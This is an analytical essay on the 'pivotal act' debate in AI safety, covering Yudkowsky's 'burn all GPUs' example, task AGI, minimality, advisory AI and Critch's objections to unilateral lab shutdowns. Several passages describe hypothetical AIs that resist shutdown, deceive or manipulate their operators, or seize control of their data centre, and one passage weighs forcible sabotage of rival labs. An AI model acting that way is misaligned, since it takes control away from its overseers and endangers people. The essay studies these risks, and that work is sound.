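# Must a Safe Superintelligence Shut Down AI Labs? Gentler Forms of the "Pivotal Act"

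## What a pivotal act is and why shutting down AI labs became the usual example

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that ensures humanity survives advanced AI, or at least drastically improves its chances. People usually imagine someone using a powerful AI to perform it, and the most common example is forcibly shutting down every other AI laboratory or destroying the world's AI chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term, but his definition doesn't mention laboratories or chips, and it allows much gentler acts.

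Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI at or above human level across most intellectual work. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay that shares Yudkowsky's outlook, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected them for it. A superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Older writing often says "AGI" where others would say "superintelligence". Yudkowsky also does this when he describes an AGI that can design working nanotechnology.

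An AI is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its operators intend, or what is good. For a pivotal act, the standard can be much lower. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out one pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips first sold for drawing video game graphics. AI developers now use them to train and run their models. In this debate, "GPUs" generally means any AI chips, including Google's TPUs.

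### A guarded term

Yudkowsky set out the idea in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The entry, *Pivotal act*, reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market fall short, because they would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Even a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies is listed only as a borderline case.

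At first "pivotal" also covered bad events, such as an AI taking over the universe. This caused confusion, because how hard a pivotal act would be depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts as one. In November 2021 the entry was changed, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to match how researchers already talked. "Pivotal act" now means a good event, "existential catastrophe" means a bad one, and "astronomically significant event" covers both. Earlier texts may use "pivotal" in the older sense.

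Yudkowsky also called the term "guarded", meaning that people would be tempted to stretch it and should resist. He had grant-seekers in mind. Suppose a funder offers money for AI safety, and an applicant wants to write a paper about self-driving lorries putting truckers out of work, because they are sure they can finish it. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Even if each link holds, the paper is only one of many small inputs, and the world is in as much danger as before.

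Yudkowsky's contrasting case in the Arbital entry is a limited AI that can scan human brains and run them as software. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to think for each day that passes outside. The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, but the event is pivotal because it replaces a rushed race with centuries of unhurried work that would not otherwise have been possible. It also leaves every other lab operating, as do some of the entry's other candidates, such as raising human intelligence well beyond that of the smartest people alive. Only one candidate, preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, looks much like a shutdown, and he hoped the prevention would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable.

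A card game illustrates which acts count as pivotal. The aces in the deck are superintelligences, red for those that turn out well and black for those that turn out badly, and the many other cards are ordinary AI systems. Someone deals until an ace appears. With *r* red aces and *b* black ones in a shuffled deck, the chance that the first ace is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). That chance doesn't depend on the number of other cards or the speed of the dealing, so a new chess program or voice assistant doesn't change it, and neither does dealing one per cent slower. A card that turned the aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, even though the dealing goes on. In Yudkowsky's view, a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because the players would face the same game afterwards.

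The ruling on the 51 per cent card is disputable, since fifty such cards would win the game. One critic, commenting on the 2022 forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that the term artificially divides a continuous range of actions and leads people to look for heroic ones. The critic noted that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of precaution, and hardly ever with a single bold measure. A defender of the term answered that AGI has no precedent to generalise from, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future unless somebody deliberately does something large. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of the critic's point by saying that nobody would need the category if anyone could reliably quantify what each intervention contributes. It seems best to treat the threshold as a discipline for choosing what to work on, though it doesn't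 show that small improvements can never add up.

The same post also criticised the loose use of "pivotal" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Delay helps only if someone uses the time to make AGI safe. A commenter made a similar point in the discussion, writing that a six-year delay is enough if there is a second plan that will succeed as long as humanity survives those six years, but that without such a plan the delay has to last until the alignment problem is solved.

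### Why one safe system is not enough

By the time of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was describing the pivotal act more narrowly, as something that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. The reasoning goes back at least to a September 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and the more optimistic Richard Ngo about how hard alignment would be. Yudkowsky expected that, even if things went well, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would increase its AGI's intelligence until it destroyed everything. Whoever built AGI first would have to use that period to prevent this.

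On this view, it doesn't help much for the first lab to be careful, because building a safe system doesn't by itself stop the next lab from building a dangerous one. Building something too weak to be dangerous doesn't help either. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of a sponge, which is safe but won't stop a competitor from ending the world six months later. If all the leading developers held back, they would only postpone the deadline, since chips are everywhere, researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous system. Yudkowsky thought only a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would remove the deadline.

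He then argued that people could not avoid the problem by finding a "pivotal weak act", one that an AI could perform while too weak to hurt anybody. If such an act needed no great intelligence, people could do it today without AGI, and apparently they can't. If it does need great intelligence, an AI able to perform it would not be weak enough to be safe, and the operators would be depending on its alignment.

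The time estimates are Yudkowsky's judgement, and he offered no data for them. The step about weak acts relies on nobody having found one, which is some evidence but not proof. I think the core of the argument survives both objections, because one lab's good conduct plainly does not bind another. The argument depends most on the premise that a single unsafe superintelligence is fatal however many safe ones already exist. If an aligned AI with a head start could contain a later unaligned one, a second lab's mistake would be survivable, and nobody would have to stop that lab from working. Solving alignment does not by itself provide this protection. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes a world in which AGIs faithfully obey their owners and nobody performs a pivotal act, and the likely result there is a growing number of AGIs able to improve themselves, each serving whoever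 holds it.

### Burning the GPUs

Yudkowsky's standard example is "burn all GPUs". The version in the 2021 conversation was to build self-replicating nanomachines that work in the open air and do nothing except find and melt GPUs.

Yudkowsky did not propose actually destroying the world's GPUs. In *AGI Ruin* he called the example a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act requires. Every real pivotal act he knew of lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies people consider respectable to discuss. He expected that naming one would outrage listeners, so he chose an example he could truthfully say he did not advocate, which would let him get back to the subject. He also thought the GPU plan was a poor choice technically, because machines searching the whole planet for chips would face endless complications, and the AI behind them would be needlessly hard to align. He told Ngo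 that he had another act in mind, which would be easier to align an AI for and just as far outside the Overton window. He did not say what it was, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is gentler than his example.

Yudkowsky also used the example to test other people's alignment proposals. He would ask how a proposed technique could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs, and he found that many proposals failed at that point. Either the system could not do anything so powerful, or it could and the technique no longer applied. These two uses may explain why the example came to stand for the whole concept. Mayer (2023) complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What you Think they are* that many people hear "pivotal act" and think of some dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI.

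Taken literally, the example would not be pivotal, because people would make more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power of all AI chips sold by early 2026 at more than that of 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments alone equaled 2 million H100s in computing power.

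When sales double at a steady rate, each doubling period adds about as much as all the earlier periods together (1, 2 and 4 add up to 7, and the next number is 8). So if every AI chip vanished tomorrow while the factories and orders carried on as before, the world would regain its present capacity in one doubling period, or roughly nine months. It could take longer, because making chips requires computers and customers might hesitate to replace hardware that somebody had just melted, though they might also pay a great deal to replace it quickly. Still, nine months falls within the three months to two years that Yudkowsky originally gave the world.

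The people who burned the chips would probably be arrested and unable to do it again. To make the effect last, they would need an AI that keeps watching for new chips and destroys them, and a definition of "chip" that no engineer could design around. Enforcing this permanently would be a much larger undertaking than destroying the existing chips once.

### quila's question

In 2024 a forum writer called quila asked why anyone should settle for acts like shutting down laboratories or taking GPUs apart with nanotechnology. These may be the most direct actions, or the easiest to imagine, but a superintelligence isn't limited to simple ones. Quila suggested having it pick the least adversarial act that works.

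quila's version would make the world robust against whatever might go wrong in other AI projects, so that the people running those projects could carry on while it happened. The reason for wanting this lies in the present. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had argued that planning a shutdown breeds distrust long before anyone can carry it out, and quila wanted an act that people would have no cause to fear in advance. The standard quila invoked was functional decision theory, which, put loosely, tells an agent to choose the policy with the best results once one counts how others respond when they predict it.

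The question assumes that someone already has a superintelligence they can use safely. The usual objection is that an AI might be aligned well enough for a crude task but not for a gentle one, so people would dare to ask only for simple things, even if the AI could do more. quila accepted that much depends on this, and an edit to the post says the disagreement comes down to what the first safe superintelligence will look like. quila expected a system that suggests actions for people to take, but would support using a task-performing agent for pivotal acts if that turned out to be the most feasible kind.

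### Force, acting alone, secrecy and control

"Shut down the other labs" runs together four properties that can occur separately.

Force is the most conspicuous feature of shutting down AI labs. Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) uses "forcibly" for acts that violate, or threaten to violate, others' property or the norms of public communication. By this definition, a shutdown that hurts nobody is still forcible, and so is a flood of AI-written propaganda.

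Whether one actor carries out a pivotal act alone is separate from whether the act destroys other people's property. An alliance of governments could burn chips together, and a single company could upload fifty researchers without touching anyone's property. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch objected specifically to one actor trying to bring about the decisive change alone. He contrasted this with a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring it about in steps.

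Secrecy and lasting control also vary independently. A lab could announce its shutdown plan years ahead, or upload its researchers and tell no one. Melting the chips once would give nobody lasting control, whereas a treaty organisation with inspectors in every data centre would have a great deal of control even if every state had joined openly and by choice. Someone who opposes "pivotal acts" might be objecting to force, secrecy or lasting control, and an argument against secrecy, for example, doesn't apply to an act that is forcible and public.

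For each alternative to a shutdown, there are three things to ask:

1. Does it stop later unsafe AI, either by preventing people from building it or by making it survivable when they do?
2. What must the operators trust the AI to do?
3. Whom does it threaten, and would they know beforehand?

Curing cancer threatens nobody, but it fails on the first question because it does not stop later AI. Burning all GPUs does badly on all three questions. It stops later AI only if it is permanently enforced, and it requires trusting an AI with self-replicating machines in the open air. It also threatens everyone who owns an AI chip, especially American companies. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10 per cent in China.

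## Why a crude act might be safer to ask for than a kind one

Burning all GPUs does badly on those three questions, but there is a serious argument for asking an AI to do something like it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI alignment for many years, raised it in a reply to quila, suggesting that a kind request could be more dangerous than a crude one while alignment is only partly solved. A request to "make the world safe without upsetting anyone" leaves the AI to decide what "safe" means, whose feelings count, and what it may do to avoid upsetting them.

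### Tasks that end

The argument assumes a task AGI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines as an AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. The alternative is a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. A benevolent sovereign might aim at what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

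Arbital describes the gain from building a task AGI instead of a sovereign as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A task AGI can stop and ask when an order is ambiguous, provided it notices the ambiguity. It needs only as much power as its tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its builders also have less to describe. Describing "cure cancer" adequately, including that the patients should survive, is hard, but it is probably easier than describing everything people value.

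An AI given a limited task may not limit its effort, though. Suppose an AI scores 1 if a certain car is pink and 0 otherwise, and it maximises its expected score. Once it is 99.9 per cent sure that the car is pink, it can still gain 0.0009 by becoming 99.99 per cent sure, and it loses no points for the extra effort. It might post guards around the car, or treat anyone who could switch the AI off as a threat to the car staying pink. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes the general point that most goals which don't specifically value human welfare favour killing everyone if there is an easy and reliable way to do it. Builders would need what Arbital calls mild optimisation, where the AI paints the car and stops because it isn't trying very hard. Arbital lists this as an open problem.

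They would also want corrigibility, meaning that the AI lets people correct it or shut it down. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that allows its own shutdown without seeking it. He compared training an AI to be corrigible to teaching a system that understands arithmetic to make an exception and answer 555 for 222 + 222. He still thought this less hopeless than CEV, which he considered far out of reach for a first attempt. So he preferred narrow tasks only by comparison, and he expected both approaches to fail with the methods people had.

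### The least dangerous thinking

According to Arbital's *Minimality principle*, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later AGIs from destroying the world. "Least dangerous" here means the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the plan whose physical actions look mildest. The same rule applies inside the AI. If searching for strategies in every possible domain at once is dangerous, the designers should have the AI do most of its work within one domain and ask permission before each wider search.

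A search across all domains is dangerous partly because some of those domains involve people. An AI that searches only chemical structures might return a useless material, but one that searches everything might find that the easiest way to get its material is to mislead the operator who approves the budget.

In the discussion of quila's post, one commenter imagined an AI that writes very convincing arguments for voting and parliamentary systems. The arguments would inspire citizens and legislators to repair their government and solve the AI problem through the proper channels. Another commenter replied by quoting the minimality principle. The plan uses only speech and destroys nobody's property, but the AI would need to know what moves millions of people, and that knowledge could also be used on its operators.

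The table compares persuasion with two other acts.

| Act | What the AI must understand | Must it model human minds? | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling AI chips worldwide | Chemistry, machine design, movement through the open air, and what counts as an AI chip | Little to build the machines, more if owners hide or redesign their chips | Usually in plain sight: the wrong machines melt, or people get hurt. If the machines copy themselves, it may be too late to stop them |
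| Securing the world's software | Programs, processors and networks, and what each program should do | Somewhat, since many break-ins start with someone tricking a person | A bad patch crashes programs. A hidden back door shows only when someone uses it |
| Persuading governments to stop dangerous projects | Politics, institutions and individual officials | Yes, in detail | Perhaps not at all, because officials whom the AI has misled will sincerely agree with it |

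If modelling human minds is the most dangerous kind of thinking, the persuasion plan is the most dangerous of the three to ask for and the chip plan the least, even though most people would call persuasion the mildest and the chip plan the harshest. Yudkowsky worries about minds in particular because people understand them so badly. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics. Hypnosis, psychosis and optical illusions suggest that human minds also work in ways people don't know about. An official could read the AI's whole strategy for persuading them and not understand why it worked.

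The last column matters as much as the one about minds. An AI's mistake in chemistry leaves the operators' judgement intact, so they can use it to find the mistake, but a mistake in persuasion may impair the judgement of the people who would have to notice it.

But material skill can be deadly too. In Yudkowsky's usual story of how an AGI would kill everyone, it orders proteins by email and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them, which starts a chain of ever more capable nanomachines. He wrote that a GPU-burner would be working in a dangerous domain at a dangerous level of intelligence. He also considered the plan needlessly hard to align, so burning all GPUs fails the minimality principle as well. A machine that the AI builds in a sealed room and that people can examine before using, such as a brain scanner for uploading researchers, would fit the principle much better.

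"Persuasion" also covers very different activities. An AI could show a government that a rival's AI is dangerous by designing a test that any competent engineer can repeat. To do this, it must understand AI systems but needs to know almost nothing about the minister who reads the results. The minimality principle counts heavily against arguments tailored to their readers' minds, but much less against evidence that readers can check.

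### Why nobody has found a weak pivotal act

An act that needs no dangerous thinking at all would be better still, but Yudkowsky claimed that no such "pivotal weak act" exists. In one of his examples in *AGI Ruin*, which involves persuasion, someone uses GPT-4 to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter, and public debate improves. He thought this would be "cool", but that Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world six months later. On this view, safe persuasion would change too little, because persuasion strong enough to stop every laboratory could also be used on the operators.

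A commenter on a later discussion offered a more general reason to believe the claim. A pivotal AI must be able to disrupt other laboratories' plans. The laboratory that built it has a plan too, probably with similar defences, so the AI could probably defeat its makers and take full control of the data centre it runs in. Yudkowsky compared such a system to a nuclear core, which is safe only while engineers actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. The AI's makers also couldn't refine it by trial and error, because they couldn't make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs.

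The commenter's argument is convincing for acts that other people resist. It is much weaker for acts that nobody resists, such as designing a brain scanner, where the only obstacle is technical. For those acts, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that any technical problem hard enough to be pivotal takes a generally dangerous intelligence to solve. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is some evidence against this. It far outperformed earlier methods on a problem that had occupied biologists for decades, and its developers had no reason to fear that it would outwit them. It shows that great technical ability can be safe in one domain, but it did not reduce the danger from AGI, and nobody has produced an example that is both safe and pivotal.

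### How narrow a superhuman agent can be

The case for the crude act depends on an AI that understands materials very well but people poorly. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes such an AI, whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. It could still invent and build nanotechnology, but it would be worse at working out what its operators mean, because that also requires modelling a mind.

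Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains why such an AI is hard to build. An AGI's abilities to think about cars and about planes come from the same general machinery, so engineers can't set them to different strengths as they could with separate handmade modules. Two forum writers differed on whether an AI's dangerous abilities could be kept low while it excelled at nanotechnology, and neither had an experiment to settle the matter. One expected that any AI able to design working nanotechnology would already be well beyond human level at hacking and able to form deep strategies involving its operators. The other hoped that researchers could build a superhuman nanotechnologist that was at or below human level at everything dangerous.

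Another objection, from a commenter on the behaviourist genie, is that if a method of controlling an AI works only until the AI starts thinking about people, the method is deeply flawed and will probably cause trouble some other way. This is fair if the operators rely on the restriction alone. The objection is weaker if the restriction is one precaution among several, as Arbital intended, since the genie would still need most of the other safety work.

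The restriction could also apply to size or location. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and others, one participant suggested an AI that thinks only about structures smaller than 10 micrometres, or about one particular volume of five cubic feet. Someone objected that an AI building nanotechnology in a one-metre cube, and ignoring everything outside, might give off as much waste heat as a nuclear bomb. The participant answered that operators could put the cube in Antarctica and watch for by-products. Waste heat is much easier to detect than sabotage, because the AI has not designed it to escape notice. The proposal depends on controlling what an AI thinks about, and the participant didn't know what research would make that possible.

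quila attacked the argument from another side, by denying that the crude order is simple. Anyone who wants to specify it formally has to define "GPU", "AI lab" and "the shutdown of an AI lab". quila suspected that these definitions would be more complex than QACI, a proposal for formally specifying everything an AI should aim for. People discussing the GPU plan had run into similar trouble. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and thousands of home computers can share a single training run. One of them mentioned a rule to destroy anything that performs more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second "except humans, of course", which obliges the AI to know what a human is.

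The definitions don't have to be formal, because a system that learns from examples can recognise a graphics card without a written definition. If it gets borderline cases wrong, some people lose their games consoles, whereas a comparable error about human welfare could be much worse. quila is right about a shutdown in the open world, where the AI must also avoid hospitals, respond to people who hide their chips and judge how much disruption is acceptable. In one commenter's draft of a pivotal order, the speaker asks for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible, then tells the AI to interpret all this as the speaker intends. To follow that last instruction, the AI would need most of the understanding that a crude order was supposed to make unnecessary.

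Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky under Arbital's entry on task AGI. He doubted that an AI could carry out orders harmlessly unless it was good at predicting what its user would call harm. He argued that an AI that can predict this can usually also predict what the user would order, so asking each time is a heavy burden that adds little safety. Christiano also expected the AI's mistakes to be mild. Even without a subtle grasp of human values, an AI that acts on predictions of its user's orders would still predict that the user would not order something that foreseeably led to his own death.

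Yudkowsky replied that an AI might make a burrito with few side effects without knowing what people would think about AI burrito-making and its long-term effect on society. He also feared that an AI searching for proposals its user would approve might find one that the user approves by mistake and that kills them, even though the AI predicted the approval correctly. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that a sovereign would be a lot harder to build than a cautious task AGI, but left some probability that the difference was as small as 1 per cent.

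The argument against asking a partly aligned agent for kindness is therefore sound, but it supports much less than a worldwide shutdown. It favours physical tasks that take place in a confined space, come to an end and leave something people can inspect. Melting the world's chips has none of these properties and would leave the operators with a weapon. Yudkowsky himself remarked that nanomachines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things with little further work. Arbital calls the resulting temptation moral hazard. The operators of a task AGI face it for as long as they give it orders, whereas the makers of a sovereign face it mainly during construction.

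### An AI that only gives advice

quila's alternative to a task AGI was a non-agentic system that advises people and leaves the acting to them. Building a task agent would take a general method for making a superintelligence follow whatever policy its makers specify, and quila didn't expect anyone to find it. With an adviser, people would not have to define kindness for a machine, because they could read several plans and choose a kind one.

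In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a design of this type in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" combines a model of the world, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts explicitly track uncertainty, so that the system doesn't commit to one theory when several fit the data. Bengio and his colleagues want it to help scientists and to check actions that AI agents propose, so that people can block those that are too likely to cause harm. The paper is a research plan and doesn't demonstrate a superhuman system of this kind.

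Such a system does nothing until people act on its answers, so its safety depends on whether they can tell good answers from bad. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that they can't, because a pivotal plan must draw on facts that the AI has discovered and people don't know. Otherwise, people would have thought of the plan already. So they can't work out everything the plan will do, because if they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that domain.

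This is too strong as a general rule, because people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Arbital describes an extreme version, an oracle (a question-answering AI) that may only prove theorems its operators have chosen in advance. A simple program verifies each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This leaves the oracle hardly any way to manipulate anybody, but there is also no obvious way to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. The entry says MIRI would make the oracle a high priority if someone thought of one. No program can verify a plan that involves ministries, factories and foreign armies.

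The risk depends largely on what people ask. "What should we do to prevent a catastrophe?" makes the system search through possible plans and predict how its readers will react to the one it names, which is close to the thinking that makes persuasion dangerous. "How likely is the treaty we have drafted to start a war?" requires a forecast about a plan that people wrote and already understand. Checking the actions of other AI systems, as Bengio and his colleagues propose, is more like the treaty question. Even then, people have to get the system to explain itself without choosing whatever explanation best satisfies the listener, which Arbital lists as an unsolved problem.

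The crude act loses its advantage if the system only gives advice. Describing a gentle plan takes no more alignment than describing a violent one, and people are better at checking a plan that uses inspections and software updates than one that uses self-replicating machines. If the advice were dishonest, a recipe for nanomachines would be the worst advice to have followed. The drawback is that people would have to carry out the advice themselves, which is slow, and Yudkowsky estimated in 2021 that they might have as little as three months.

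### A superintelligence that is fully aligned

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, disputes that narrow tasks are easier. A standard example of a narrow task is to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. Kosoy pointed out that "undesirable side effects" covers much of what people care about. She thought "the utility function of a given agent", meaning what the agent's choices tend to maximise, was a natural concept that should have a fairly short mathematical definition. If so, aligning a full superintelligence could be easier than confining one to a narrow task.

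Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows what humanity's utility function is. Researchers would have to infer it from data gathered while their AI was still weak, and from human judges whom a stronger AI could fool or kill. Kosoy's scheme, PreDCA, is designed to avoid relying on judges. The AI works out which programs, including human minds, the universe was running before anyone switched the AI on, and takes its goals from those. Fooling people afterwards wouldn't help it, because it can't change what their minds were doing earlier. But the scheme assumes that people have roughly well-defined utility functions and that an AI can identify minds in a physical description of the world, and Kosoy acknowledged that the concepts involved are far from trivial to define.

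Someone else in the discussion accepted that Kosoy might be right about the difficulty in principle, but doubted that anyone could get CEV working in the few months or years after the first AGI. A version of CEV that was 95 per cent right might also cause far more suffering than a small task that was 95 per cent right. Kosoy hoped that researchers would do most of the work on alignment before they knew how to build AGI. If they don't, the objection about time is hard to answer, and a project in a hurry has good reason to prefer the small task.

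In a separate discussion, Kosoy proposed rules of conduct for a project that has an aligned superintelligence. A commenter replied that the purpose of a pivotal act is to find something useful to do with the least advanced AI that will suffice, a question that hardly makes sense with an aligned superintelligence. Kosoy said she knew this, but that the AI MIRI has in mind would still be very superhuman in particular domains. She added that the project has to tell everyone else honestly what its AI is going to do, whatever people call the plan.

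The commenter was right about where the idea came from, and this helps quila's argument. The reason to prefer a crude act is that people can't yet trust the AI with a complicated one. That reason no longer applies once they have a superintelligence they can trust with either. They could still choose to shut down the other laboratories by force, but they would have to show that nothing gentler would work.

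## How planning a shutdown affects rivals before it happens

A lab that intends to shut down its competitors has to hire people and deal with other organisations for years before its AI is powerful enough to do it. Critch argued in 2022 that the intention does damage during those years, both inside the lab and among its rivals, even if the lab never gets the chance to act on it.

### Damage inside the lab and outside it

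He gave four examples of forcible methods. In cyber sabotage, the lab hacks its competitors' computers and destroys their data. In physical sabotage, it sends tiny robots to find and destroy AI hardware without directly harming anyone. In social sabotage, it generates mass media campaigns until competitors are legally forced to close. In a threat, it demonstrates one of these powers and then bargains with competitors to shut down "or else".

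Critch expected a lab with such a plan to have three problems. First, the people it hires must at least tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, so they will struggle to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, and those institutions will stop wanting to work with them. Second, team members will start to distrust each other. As the team grows and people leave for other employers, a newcomer's ordinary disagreement can look like a sign that they will betray the plan. Third, if the team gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. In his follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that a chief executive who employs such people has to wonder whether one of them will leave with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company.

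A lab that plans to shut down its rivals gives them reasons to race and to be afraid. A rival that expects the winner to take everything has more to lose by coming second, including any say over the future and the chance to apply its own ideas about safety. The rival also learns, perhaps from someone who has changed jobs, that the lab is willing to invade its property. Its staff may fear for their lives, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt people. Critch thought both effects would make rivals more desperate and more willing to take risks.

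He offered no measurements, and could hardly have had any, since by his own account no successful lab had adopted the idea. He had, however, met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated forcible shutdowns. The nearest comparison is with states. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says that merely believing an adversary is months from AGI can destabilise international order, because rivals act on rumours. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis, even when the fear is unjustified. They also give reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless.

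One commenter told Critch that labs already have so many incentives to race that an intention to shut others down would add little. One of those incentives is concern about safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it "benevolent preemption" when a lab hurries because it believes its rivals are less careful. Such a lab may not want to harm anybody. So Critch's argument seems stronger about rivals' fear than about their racing, because companies compete all the time but don't normally expect a competitor to destroy their data centres.

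### The step Critch rejected

The case for a forcible shutdown, as Critch had heard it from dozens of people, has three steps:

1. AGI is dangerous and could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware.

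Critch accepted the first two steps, except that he would have written "the world" instead of "the group" in the second. He rejected the third because it assumes the group has to do everything itself. A lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

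Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't need a nuclear explosion. People could use them if an AI had leaked onto the internet, or if an irresponsible country was developing AGI unsafely. But he opposed AI developers planning to build this capability. One reason was that an AGI that carries out the attack, or merely recommends it, might be deceiving its operators. The other was that the plan would cause racing and fear before anyone carried it out.

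This distinction changes who holds the power, but it is still a power to use force. People may well fear it less if a public authority holds it and has rules about when to use it, just as most people would rather missiles were held by the army than by a software company. This does not reassure a government that suspects it is the "irresponsible country".

### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the problems with acting together. He argued that an opponent of acting alone has to show either that it is so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for it would not reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for joint action by governments. He assumed that most opponents believed the second, and pointed out that Critch had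 not argued for it. He estimated that aiming for a unilateral act makes a successful pivotal act more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after accounting for how other people react to the intention.

Wentworth's evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that may make them deadlier or more transmissible. The world still had not banned it, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations. He thought a ban on dangerous AI would be much harder because the worst problems with AI, unlike a plague, are ones people don't notice, and because people stand to make a fortune from AI but not from gain-of-function research.

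Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act in isolation, ignoring the years of panic any project would cause before it could carry out the act. Wentworth agreed that the intention would cause problems, but said this didn't settle which aim was more likely to succeed. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that "should be vastly simpler".

Governments did act on gain-of-function research, though slowly. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) begins in early 2012, when US officials called a virologist to Bethesda to read two draft papers about altering a lethal bird flu virus. After several accidents and security failures in 2014, the White House asked two expert bodies to recommend improvements, as Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee. By 2024, a government committee had to evaluate such work before it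 could receive federal money, according to Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024). A stronger policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That April, Mills wrote in *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2025) that President Trump was preparing to crack down on virology research. For years before Covid, scientists had kept the debate among themselves.

One government did act on evidence of danger, but it took more than a decade, and much of the pressure came after a pandemic. That is far too slow if the world has only the three months to two years that Yudkowsky expected. The delay would matter less if the demonstrations began many years before AGI, but Critch did not say how early they would come. About a year after his comment, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for it because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping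 AI development, although he still didn't expect a ban. Government actions on AI in 2026 are more direct evidence than anything in virology.

Wentworth asked the right question but gave no calculation for his "orders of magnitude". A unilateral shutdown may also be much harder than it looks. Another commenter pointed out that every government would treat the lab as an enemy, so its AI would have to be able to defeat their armed forces. Critch showed that step 3 does not follow from the first two, but not that governments would act in time.

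Someone in the same discussion proposed a compromise in which a lab would build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to shut down dangerous projects, and keep a unilateral shutdown as a backup. The reply was that this could easily turn into the unilateral plan, because the lab would decide when persuasion had failed. The compromise would also leave most of Critch's problem in place, since rivals would still face a lab prepared to attack them and would know that their own reluctance to cooperate might trigger an attack.

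### One act or many

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* separates the change in the world from the way it comes about. A pivotal outcome is a safer state of the world, such as one where automatic defences can stop rogue AI (Critch's "AI immune system"). One institution could impose that outcome alone through a pivotal act, or several states and companies could each put part of it in place through a pivotal process. Critch thought a process would be safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once or keep alarming everyone. He admitted coordination would be very difficult and didn't predict that humanity would manage it.

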